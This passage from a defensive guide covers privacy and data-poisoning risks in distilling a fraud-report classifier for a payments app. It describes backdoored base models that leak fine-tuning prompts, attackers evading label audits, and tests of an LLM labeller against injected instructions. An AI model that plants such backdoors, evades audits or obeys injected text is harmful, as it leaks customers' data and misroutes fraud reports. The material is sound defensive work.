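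Later training steps would normally overwrite this record, so Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that the first update also switches the unit off for almost all later inputs. This preserves the captured message until training ends. If two messages in the same batch activate one unit, the division gives a weighted average of the two, so the attacker tries to make each unit respond to few inputs. LoRA should stop this version of the attack, since a unit with frozen weights cannot record anything.

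The attacker also needs the finished weights, which the company might publish or lose in a break-in. Later attacks require less. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered base models so that membership inference worked much better after fine-tuning.

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained open generative models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating prompts from the data later used to fine-tune them. The attacker then needed only to send requests to the fine-tuned model. They extracted 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word in a practical setting and 94.9% in more favourable conditions. The models had between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers also tried to detect the backdoor, but an improved attack could get past their method.

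The payments app's training set also has 5,000 examples, but its student would train to write labels rather than long answers, which may affect how much it memorizes. A BERT-style classifier that outputs only two scores cannot repeat a customer's message, even if someone tampered with its base model. A generative student can repeat messages unless the app restricts its output to the two labels and checks this on its own server. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model, protects more generally, but Feng and Tramèr warn that the loose settings many teams choose are unsafe with an untrusted base model.

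### Redaction and its failures

Redaction means removing personal details from a message, or replacing them with tags such as [NAME] and [PHONE], before storing it. Redacting before logging protects every later copy. If the developer redacts only when exporting the training file, the log still contains the original messages. As with pruning, the developer must make the same changes to live messages.

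A tool with a low error rate can still miss many details. If 5,000 messages contain 3,000 names, phone numbers and account numbers, a tool that finds 98% of them will miss 60. One miss can be enough, as the code-editing company Cursor discovered after the Fireworks break-in.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding assistant. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the records came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their data. An attacker took the key and copied the records, most of which dated from 2025. Some still contained passwords or access keys that redaction should have removed. These passwords and keys affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, but they let the attacker into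 several of Cursor's internal tools.

There the attacker found another credential and used it on 29 October to put a malicious version of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension tried to give the attacker lasting access to users' computers, and up to 5,000 developers may have installed it (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Better redaction would have stopped the attack, as would deleting the old records once Cursor no longer needed them.

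Removing names from the database columns does not remove private details that people type in the text. The Notion transcripts mostly lacked authors' names and workspace identifiers, but UA.News points out that they still contained whatever users had written, including any passwords. Someone who knew a customer could also recognise her just from what she described.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this second problem in *A False Sense of Privacy* by testing whether someone who knew a few harmless facts about a person could find the matching record in a redacted dataset and learn more from it. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe patients. The figure would probably be lower for a payments app, because most messages to it are shorter and less detailed than those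 descriptions. But the message about the flat could still identify its sender to her landlord, her bank or a friend, even without her name.

More thorough redaction would also remove information that the classifier needs. If the payments app replaced every business name with [SHOP], the fake shop's owners could no longer use their shop's name as a trigger, but the classifier would also be unable to recognise a shop that several honest customers had reported. Amounts and dates can matter too, because £240 leaving an account minutes after a phone call helps identify a message as a fraud report. Phone numbers, passwords and full account numbers rarely help to choose a label, so the company can remove them with little effect on accuracy. Because other sensitive details will remain, it has to decide how long to keep the messages and how many people and suppliers should have them.

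## Screening the training data and limiting what any source can do

If the payments app's training file contains only messages and labels, the developers can't tell whether 100 similar messages came from 100 customers or from one. They need to know who sent each message to limit how much one customer can influence the classifier, and to find an account's messages if they learn months later that it belonged to a fraudster.

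### Origin records and caps

An *origin record* is a set of extra columns in the training file that show where each example came from. For the payments app, the useful columns are the account, the date, how the text arrived, who or what chose the label, which model and prompt were in use, and which rule selected the example. The account column should hold a code that only the company can link to a customer, since the training provider doesn't need the account number. When staff close an account for fraud, the developers can use this column to delete its examples and then retrain. They couldn't do this for the synthetic prompts that Bedrock adds, because those have no account.

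The developers can also use the account column to cap the number of training examples per account. With a cap of two, attackers need at least 50 accounts to plant 100 examples. How much this helps depends on how hard accounts are to get. Opening 50 accounts with a payments company that checks identity documents is much harder than opening 50 on a website that asks only for an email address, though attackers can also buy or steal accounts.

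Limiting the number of messages per account also removes examples from honest heavy users. Suppose that in a month 12,000 accounts send one message each, 2,000 send two, and 500 small shops send eight. The shops write 4,000 of the 20,000 messages, so a random sample of 5,000 would include about 1,000 of theirs. If the developers first keep at most two messages per account, 17,000 remain, and a sample of 5,000 would include about 294 from the shops. The shops' share of the training examples falls from 20% to 6%, although they still write 20% of the live messages. If they report a kind of fraud that other customers rarely encounter, such as false refund claims, the classifier may get worse at recognising it.

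Capping before sampling also increases the number of accounts attackers need. Each remaining message has a 29% chance of selection, so they would need about 170 accounts to get 100 examples into the training set. The developers should choose each account's two messages at random, so that attackers can't write messages to suit the selection rule.

Some records, such as a conversation between a buyer and a shop, belong to more than one person. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes an algorithm for this case that keeps as many records as it can without letting anyone exceed the per-person cap.

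A cap on each source's share of the whole training set may still be too loose for a rare label such as "fraud report", so the developers could set a second cap for each label. They could limit annotators in the same way. If nobody may label more than 5% of the fraud reports, the company needs at least 20 annotators, but a bribed annotator can mislabel only about 12 reports instead of 50.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

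A *label audit* looks for wrong labels among the examples that remain. A common version has four steps:

1. Run every text through an encoder, a model that turns it into an embedding.
2. For each text, find the $k$ others with the most similar embeddings.
3. Calculate the share of those neighbours that have a different label.
4. Remove or relabel the texts with the highest shares, or send them to a person.

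In symbols, the suspicion score of example $i$ is:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $y$ is the label in the file. If the message about the missing £240 is labelled "other" and 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "fraud report", its score is 0.85. A simple rule is to act on any score above 0.5.

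Removing a suspicious example loses its text, while relabelling keeps the text but creates a new error if the original label was right. The choice matters most for unusual messages. An honest report about a flat that doesn't exist may resemble ordinary questions about rent payments, so its correct label may look wrong. Automatic removal would then delete examples of the rare kinds of fraud that the classifier most needs to learn. With 5,000 examples, staff could instead read everything the audit flags.

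Attackers can defeat the audit by sending many similar messages. If all 100 planted messages are near-copies with the label "other", the 20 nearest neighbours of each one are also planted, so all 100 score zero. The developers should remove near-duplicates before the audit and ignore neighbours from the same account.

The audit can also make a teacher's consistent mistake worse. Suppose the teacher has labelled 40 of the 50 reports about fake landlords "other". For each of the ten correctly labelled reports, about 80% of the neighbours disagree with its label, so the audit flags it. For each of the 40 mislabelled reports, only about 20% disagree. Automatic relabelling would change the ten correct labels to "other". Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* that labelling errors and labels with similar meanings easily distort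 neighbour votes in text classification.

### Why the encoder matters

The developers could take the embeddings from the classifier they have just trained. Dey and Islam tested this choice on CIFAR-10 after changing 3% of the labels with FLIP, the label-only attack described earlier. In one test, the attack was meant to make a model classify dogs as cats whenever a faint wave pattern covered the image. They ran the same neighbour check on embeddings from several models and scored the results by AUROC, which is the AUC measure used earlier for membership inference. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

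| Source of the embeddings | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the poisoned model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

Training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs' embeddings towards the cats' embeddings, so their new neighbours agreed with the false labels. The last row is only a control, since a team with correct labels would not need an audit. It rules out the possibility that this type of model produces poor embeddings whatever labels it is trained on.

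For the payments app, the equivalent of DINOv2 is a public text encoder that has never trained on the app's labels. It may not work as well, because a fraud report and an angry complaint can use almost the same words, whereas DINOv2 separates the CIFAR-10 classes so clearly that a vote among neighbours classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. The developers could check by measuring how often a neighbour vote is right on messages that staff have labelled.

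### Better detection, worse protection

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. They compared the neighbour check with two other audits that used the same embeddings. A *prototype audit* compares each image with the average embedding of each class. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, trains a model on part of the data and flags labels in the rest that contradict its predictions. In the test with dogs and cats, they deleted 2,728 images for each audit.

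| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% |
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest AUROC gave by far the best protection. (A model trained on correct labels also mistook 6.1% of the patterned dogs for cats, so no audit could be expected to reach zero.)

AUROC can mislead in this way because it covers the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top of it. Suppose 100 of the payments app's 5,000 messages are planted, and the defender deletes the 100 ranked most suspicious. An audit that ranks 100 honest messages first and all the planted ones next has an AUROC of 0.98, but it removes none of the planted messages. Another audit ranks 90 planted messages first and the other ten last, so it removes 90 of them even though its AUROC is only 0.90.

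The embeddings also affected how much good data the team lost. SPECTRE, an older defence that searches the embeddings of a model trained on the suspect labels, deleted 10,000 of the 50,000 images, yet the attack on dogs still succeeded 51.3% of the time. On an easier pair of classes, trucks and deer, SPECTRE and the prototype audit both reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less, but SPECTRE deleted more than three times as many images.

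Dey and Islam suggest a way to estimate in advance how many images an attacker could relabel without raising suspicion. For each pair of classes, they counted the images in one class whose neighbours mostly belonged to the other. There were none for trucks and deer, and the prototype audit removed that attack. For three other pairs the count was between 72 and 265, and about a quarter of the attack's success remained after the audit. The idea is promising, but only one of the tested pairs had a count of zero, so it isn't a reliable rule. The payments app's developers could count the fraud reports whose neighbours are mostly "other" messages.

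An adaptive attacker, who knows which audit the defender uses, can hide false labels much better. Dey and Islam gave such an attacker the encoder and the scoring code, and let the attacker change only labels that would keep a low suspicion score. When the attacker targeted the prototype audit, that audit caught only 1.4% of the false labels on the dog and cat images, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. The neighbour check was also harder to evade, since at the same level of caution the attacker could change only five labels without triggering it, compared with 579 for the prototype audit.

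Hiding the attack made it much weaker, though. After an audit and retraining, the hidden attacks succeeded 14 to 24% of the time. Deleting the suspicious images lowered the success rate by only four or five percentage points, so most of the reduction came from the attacker's restricted choice of labels. The attacker did not redesign the attack around those restrictions, and a more capable attacker might succeed more often.

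### Evidence from text

There is less evidence on text, and none of it repeats Dey and Islam's comparison of encoders. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tested a related defence, which selects a cleaner subset of the training data and trains only on that. The researchers inserted the rare word "cf" as a trigger in 5% of the sentences in two film-review datasets and fine-tuned BERT. The defence removed the poisoned examples effectively, with a slight loss of accuracy on the dataset with five labels, and performed about as well as SEEP, an earlier defence for text. However, a meaningless word in 5% of sentences is a conspicuous trigger, and the name of a fake shop in natural-sounding messages could be harder to detect.

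*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for teams that have only a trained model and its training data. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that example is small, so searching for high losses finds few of these errors. The method instead uses the gradient, the direction in which an example would push the model's weights. It ignores the gradient's size and records which weights the example affects most. It then repeats this with the label changed to the most similar other class, and flags the example if the new pattern of affected weights fits that class better than the original pattern fits the original class.

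This method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on a set of images where people had got 40% of the labels wrong, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss. In all nine text settings, it picked out wrong labels better than any other score that used only the finished model. Li and colleagues studied ordinary labelling errors and random noise, so the results don't show how the method would perform against an attacker. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which many hosted services don't provide.

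Comparing labels will not find a poisoned example whose label is correct, such as a harmless delivery question that mentions the fake shop. People may miss such examples too. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that were slightly altered and correctly labelled.

A few confirmed cases can make poisoned data easier to find. SAGE's method compares each training image with a small set that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Against three attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After an incident, the payments app could similarly keep the confirmed planted messages and search for others like them, but this would still need testing on text.

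### A second labeller

A second labeller, either a person or another model, labels each text without seeing the teacher's answer. The company keeps the labels on which both agree and sends the rest to staff. With only two possible labels, an error gets through when both labellers are wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $r$, the probability of this is:

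$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The table applies this to 5,000 messages when each labeller is wrong 5% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Shared errors that get through | Disagreements for staff to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 13 | 475 |
| 0.5 | About 131 | About 238 |
| 1 | 250 | 0 |

A low rate of disagreement can therefore be a bad sign. Two copies of the same model might agree on almost everything, which would save staff time but catch very few errors.

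Two different models can share many mistakes because they were trained on much of the same public text, or because one was trained on the other's answers. Giving both the same prompt can also lead them to make the same mistakes. For example, if the app's definition of a fraud report doesn't mention fake landlords, both models may reasonably label messages about them "other". A hidden instruction that fools one model may also fool another from the same family.

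The second labeller should therefore be one that is likely to make different mistakes from the first. The company could choose a model from another family and give it examples that staff have labelled, or use people for part of the work. At ten seconds per message, labelling all 5,000 by hand would take about 14 hours. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) combines manual relabelling with language-model judges, and warns that consistent labelling errors can make evaluations misleading. Staff should also check a random sample of the labels on which both labellers agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any errors they share.

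### Training on separate parts and voting

Even a careful audit may miss some planted examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that guarantees that up to a fixed number of them can't change the answer. The method calculates a hash, a number that depends only on the example itself, and uses it to assign the example to one of $k$ parts. It trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every new message.

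Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. The worst that $\rho$ such changes can do is move $\rho$ votes from the winner to the runner-up. The winner is still ahead if:

$$n_1 - \rho > n_2 + \rho, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \rho < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

If the payments app divides its 5,000 examples into 25 parts, each classifier trains on about 200 messages, ten of them fraud reports. Suppose 19 classifiers label the message about the £240 as "fraud report" and six label it as "other". The majority label will stay the same after any six additions or deletions, because six changed votes would still leave a result of 13 to 12. A seventh could reverse it. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different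 part. If the original vote is 13 to 12, a single addition or deletion could reverse the label.

This guarantee is much too small to cover 100 planted messages. Covering them would take a margin of at least 201 votes, and so at least 201 classifiers, each trained on about 25 messages, only one or two of them fraud reports. Levine and Feizi report how accuracy changes with more parts.

| Training data | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood for half the test images |
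|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, attacker changes only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Twenty examples are enough to learn the digits but not the CIFAR-10 images. Dividing the images into more parts made the classifiers weaker, so they disagreed more often and the vote withstood fewer changes. In the last row, every classifier could learn from all the images without their labels and needed its own part only for the labels. A pretrained text model has already learned a lot from public text, so it might give the payments app a similar advantage. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if it uses the learning method that needs the least data, though this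 depends on an unproven conjecture.

The payments app could get a stronger guarantee by assigning whole accounts, instead of individual messages, to parts. All the messages from one account would then affect only one classifier, so a vote of 23 to 2 would withstand ten attacking accounts, however many messages each one sent.

The guarantee fails if a planted example can affect the other parts indirectly. When the app samples exactly 5,000 messages, each planted message it selects replaces a genuine one that might have gone to another part. An audit that compares examples across the whole file causes the same problem. To avoid this, the developers could use each message's hash to decide whether to include it, and run any audit separately within each part. Partitioning also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the base model, because all 25 classifiers would start with it.

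Running 25 models on every message also costs more. At Valdes Gonzalez's prices for sorting news stories, a million requests would cost $143 to $261, close to the $276 for the cheapest prompted model. The extra cost would hardly matter for 20,000 messages a month, but it would remove most of the savings for a large service.

### Differential privacy

Partition voting limits what a few examples can do to an answer, but it doesn't prevent the individual classifiers from memorising customers' messages. *Differential privacy*, which limits any one example's effect on the trained model, helps with both disclosure and poisoning. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ by one record. For every set $S$ of possible trained models:

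$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which Sha and colleagues set to 0.00001.

In the earlier example of membership inference, the attacker began with a 25% chance that a message was in the training set. If we ignore $\delta$, access to the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The attacker's estimate can therefore rise to at most 48% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 98% with $\varepsilon = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the formal guarantee gives this customer very little protection, although real attacks may learn much less than the bound allows.

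The same inequality limits poisoning. Suppose that, without a certain planted message, there is a 2% chance that training produces a classifier that labels a victim's report "other". With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding the message can raise that chance to at most 5.4%. A group of $K$ records can multiply the chance by up to $e^{K\varepsilon}$, so two planted messages could raise it to as much as 14.8%. With four, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for protecting one customer's privacy than for stopping an organised group.

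The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For each example in a batch $B$, the software calculates the gradient $g_i$ and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. It then adds up the results, adds random noise and updates the weights:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/C)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}\tilde g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

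The software draws the noise for each weight from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the noise's size relative to $C$. If $C$ is 1 and the unusual message about the flat has a gradient of length 5, the software would cut that length to 1. It would leave a common message's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged. The noise then helps to hide whether any particular message contributed to the update.

### Protecting a person who sent several messages

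DP-SGD normally protects individual examples, but customers care about the privacy of everything they have written. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that giving a person with $K$ records the same guarantee requires $K$ times as much noise. The payments app's cap of two would therefore double the noise. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes another option, which is to average the gradients from each person's messages and use that average in the private update.

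Either way, the company has to choose between a low cap, which wastes data, and a high one, which needs more noise. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for Yelp reviews. A lower limit on each reviewer's contribution needed less noise but lost more information from people who wrote several reviews.

The guarantee also weakens each time the company retrains. If a message stays in the training set for a year and the company retrains every month with $\varepsilon = 1$, the simple total for the 12 models is $\varepsilon = 12$. More precise accounting can lower that figure. Test runs that use the customers' messages also count toward the total. *DP-AdamW* (2025) tests a range of learning rates and other settings for each privacy level, and a company that tuned its model this way on private data would have to count every run.

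Differential privacy protects only what comes out of training. A thief who copies the log can still read every message in it, so the company also needs redaction and access controls.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with differential privacy, using 1,024 training examples per task. The tasks were sorting film reviews into two or five levels of sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy when they trained all the weights.

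| Model and task | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, two sentiments | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large, five sentiments | 46.3% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence pairs | 76.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| OPT-350M, two sentiments | 87.7% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| OPT-350M, five sentiments | 47.3% | 48.6% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M, sentence pairs | 40.8% | 47.5% | 55.5% |

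Stronger privacy lowered accuracy by about one point on the easiest task with RoBERTa-Large but by almost 15 points on sentence pairs with OPT-350M. Sha and colleagues' own method trains only selected layers, because adding noise to fewer weights does less damage. At $\varepsilon = 5$, it raised OPT-350M's average accuracy across four tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%.

The table compares levels of privacy, so it doesn't show how much performance drops compared with training without differential privacy. Sha and colleagues note that earlier work found losses of several points on standard language tasks, even with LoRA. *PLRV-O* (2025) reports smaller losses. Its BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were 90.5 to 96.4% accurate with ordinary training, and its private training method came close to those results with $\varepsilon$ at 3 or below.

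A company can also use differential privacy to generate synthetic texts and train an ordinary classifier on them. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), this lowered accuracy by about 1 to 5% in identifying the cause of death from autopsy reports. The synthetic texts also contained more grammatical errors, which could matter if staff read the training examples to check them.

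The most serious risk for the payments app is that private training makes the classifier miss fraud reports while overall accuracy still looks good. Shortening the gradients limits how strongly each of the 250 fraud reports can affect training, and noise can drown out what the reports have in common. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026) found that speech classifiers trained with $\varepsilon$ at or below 1 could collapse into choosing the most common class, and that training a student on the private model's answers reduced the problem. The release tests therefore need a separate score for fraud reports.

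## Testing the pipeline before release and at every retraining

A score for fraud reports means little if the test set contains only a few of them. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the payments app includes about 50. If the classifier finds 45, its *recall*, the share of a class that it finds, is 90%. The true figure could easily be several points away. When a classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test items right, Wilson's formula gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

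$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, the formula gives a 95% interval of 79 to 96% for 45 out of 50. For 360 out of 400, the measured recall is also 90%, but the interval narrows to 87 to 93%.

### Building a gold set

Staff would have to label a random sample of 8,000 messages to get 400 fraud reports, which would take about 22 hours at ten seconds a message. Labelling only messages that reached the fraud desk would be quicker, but that test set would leave out every fraud report the prompted classifier had sent elsewhere. If the prompted classifier labelled reports about fake landlords "other", the test set would include none of them.

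A better way is to sample separately from the messages labelled "fraud report" and those labelled "other", then scale up the results. Suppose the prompted classifier labelled 1,000 of the month's messages "fraud report" and 19,000 "other". Staff check 400 from the first group and find that 340 are fraud reports, which suggests about 850 in the whole group. They also check 2,000 from the second group and find 20 fraud reports, which suggests about 190 in that group. The prompted classifier's recall is therefore about 850 out of 1,040, or 82%. This takes 2,400 labels instead of 8,000, though the estimate of 190 is rough because it depends on only 20 fraud reports.

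Two people should label each fraud report in the gold set, independently of the teacher and of each other. Published labels can't replace this work. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas used two automated methods to search the dataset from DSPy's tutorial for mistakes and found that over 1,400 of its 10,003 training labels (14%) may be wrong.

A high score on such a dataset is hard to interpret. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on Banking77 many times, and the resulting models scored between 91.3 and 93.9% on the 3,080 official test queries. If 14% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier would score only 86%. So either the test labels are more accurate than the training labels, or the mistakes follow patterns that the models learned from the training data. In the second case,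 some of the answers marked correct are mistakes the models learned to repeat.

Testing against the teacher's labels has the same problem and can even rank a worse student above a better one. If the teacher is right about 95% of messages, a student that copies it exactly is 95% accurate and agrees with it 100% of the time. A student that corrects half of the teacher's mistakes and adds none of its own is 97.5% accurate but agrees with the teacher only 97.5% of the time.

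### Keeping training messages out of the test

Customers often write more than once about the same problem, so a random split can put one of their messages in the training set and another in the test set. If a fifth of the messages go to the test set, a customer with two messages has a 32% chance of being in both sets. For a small shop that sends eight messages a month, the chance is 83%. The team should therefore put all of an account's messages in the same set.

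The test messages should also be newer than the training messages, because a deployed classifier always works on messages written after its training. If the team trains on messages from January to March and tests on messages from April, the score will include the effect of any scam that first appeared in April. A random split of all four months would hide that effect.

Near-duplicates from different customers need a separate check. A simple measure of similarity between two texts is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words in either:

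$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

According to the statistics for Hugging Face's copy of Banking77, no text appears in both the training and test data. But the training data contains near-duplicates, such as "Is there a reason my new card hasn't arrived?" and the same question with "yet" at the end. A search for exact copies would miss this pair, even though the questions share nine of ten words, which gives them a similarity of 0.9. When the team finds a match between the training and test sets, it should delete the training message, because deleting the test message would change the gold set.

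### A second look at the DSPy test

In DSPy's tutorial, the student trained on filtered answers scored 85 out of 98 (95% interval 79 to 92%), while the teacher scored 55 out of 100 (95% interval 45 to 64%). Chance does not explain the student's lead, but the choice of queries may explain much of it.

DSPy's program takes the first 1,000 rows of Banking77's training data, shuffles them, trains on 500 and tests on another 100. The dataset's loading script on Hugging Face reads the rows in their original order, and that order is far from random. In the copy described above, the first 100 rows are all about the arrival of a card. The statistics appear to list the labels in the order in which they first occur. If each label's rows are together, the file begins like this:

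| Label | Rows | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| `card_arrival` | 153 | 153 |
| `card_linking` | 139 | 292 |
| `exchange_rate` | 112 | 404 |
| `card_payment_wrong_exchange_rate` | 167 | 571 |
| `extra_charge_on_statement` | 166 | 737 |
| `pending_cash_withdrawal` | 143 | 880 |
| `fiat_currency_support` | 126 | 1,006 |

The first 1,000 rows would then cover only seven of the 77 labels. The examples printed in the tutorial fit this explanation. The correct labels for all five test queries it shows are in the table. The teacher got two of the queries wrong, both times choosing a label outside the seven (`pending_transfer` and `card_delivery_estimate`). The filtered student got one wrong, choosing one of the seven.

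The teacher had to choose from all 77 labels. The student received the same list, but its filtered training data contained at most seven of them, so it could learn to ignore the rest. This would have helped it on the tutorial's test. But the complete official test has 40 queries for each label, so a student that always chose one of these seven could get at most 280 of 3,080 right, or 9%.

Near-duplicates may also have raised the student's score. If a test query has one close match among the 1,000 rows, there is a 50% chance that the shuffle put the match in the training set. Anyone adapting the tutorial could fix both problems by shuffling the full training data before choosing 500 rows and testing on the official test set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on that whole test set, and it got 56.1% right before fine-tuning. DSPy's teacher had a similar score, so a large gain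 from training on Banking77 is plausible, but the tutorial's test does not measure how much a one-billion-parameter student would gain across all 77 labels.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Even a clean, well-labelled test set is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 messages, a random test set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the team would need about 300,000 messages, which the payments app takes 15 months to receive. The fake shop is easier to find because 12 of 20,000 messages report it, so a random test set of 1,000 has a 45% chance of including at least one report. However, a single wrong label would look like an ordinary mistake.

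The team can instead insert possible triggers into the test messages. It could list every name and phrase that occurs in at least ten training messages and nearly always has the label "other", add each one to the same 50 fraud reports from the gold set, and rank them by how many labels change. With 2,000 candidates, this takes 100,000 requests and costs about a dollar at the prices Valdes Gonzalez found for trained models. Some innocent words will change labels too, so a person has to read the top of the list. The fake shop's name should be near the top if the attack has worked. The method would miss triggers that are a writing style or a combination of words, and any that never appear in the training data.

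### A poisoning drill

These tests cover one classifier, but the team also needs to know how many planted messages its pipeline would let through. It can measure this by attacking a copy of the pipeline. The copy should have its own storage, access keys and training jobs, so that nothing from the attack can reach the live classifier.

The planted messages should be harmless and easy to trace. The team could write fraud reports about an invented shop that no customer has mentioned, and keep a list of the reports where the screening tools cannot read it. It would then send the messages through each real entry route in turn, such as the customer form, the correction button and the annotators' queue. Writing them directly into the training file would skip the controls that the drill is meant to test.

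The first result is the number of messages left after each stage. In this invented example, 100 test accounts each send four messages and use the correction button to change the label to "other".

| Stage | Planted messages left |
|---|---|
| Sent | 400 |
| Stored with the label "other" | 360 |
| Left after a cap of two per account | 180 |
| Sampled for training | 53 |
| Left after the label audit | 22 |

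To find out what 22 planted messages can do, the team next trains classifiers with different numbers of planted messages, including none, and repeats each run with several random seeds. Souly and colleagues used this design and reported the median of five runs for fine-tuning. Repetition is essential because results can vary greatly near the threshold, as they did for Pallakonda and colleagues. If a backdoor takes hold in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, and five runs still have a 17% chance.

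The next table continues the example, with five runs in each row. The team measures attack success by adding the invented shop's name to 50 fraud reports from the gold set.

| Planted messages in training | Median attack success | Lowest and highest | Median clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8–12% | 97.5% |
| 25 | 12% | 10–30% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 46% | 14–88% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 92% | 84–96% | 97.4% |
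| 200 | 98% | 96–100% | 97.3% |

An attack with 400 messages would usually fail here because only about 22 get through. If the same share of a larger attack got through, 800 messages from 200 accounts would leave 44, enough to succeed in some runs. The team can then decide whether needing 200 accounts is a high enough barrier or whether to lower the cap. Clean accuracy barely changes in any row.

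The team should also test similar shop names. If those names change the label too, the classifier may have learned to put all reports about shops in "other", which is a broader fault than a backdoor. At $3.48 each, the cost of Pioneer's retraining run, the 25 training runs in this drill would cost about $87, which a small company can afford.

A drill only covers attacks the team thinks of, so in one drill a colleague who knows the screening rules should try to get around them, like Dey and Islam's adaptive attacker. Afterwards, the team should delete the poisoned models and search every real training file for the invented name.

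### Testing the teacher against injected text

The drill also shows how often hidden instructions change the teacher's labels, but a direct test takes less compute because it involves no training. The team takes fraud reports that the teacher labels correctly and adds an instruction to label them "other". It should vary the instruction's wording, language and position in the message.

Each test message with injected instructions needs a control, which is the same message with harmless text of the same length in the same place. If the injected text changes 9% of labels and the harmless text changes 4%, only about five percentage points are due to the instructions. The rest comes from making the message longer and harder to read.

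If none of $n$ injections works, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about $3/n$, so 300 failed injections are compatible with a success rate of up to 1%. That limit applies only to injections like the ones in the test. An attacker who finds one wording that works can use it in every message, so the team should check the success rate of the most successful wording as well as the average. The team should also repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the company edits its prompt.

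### Planted strings and exposure

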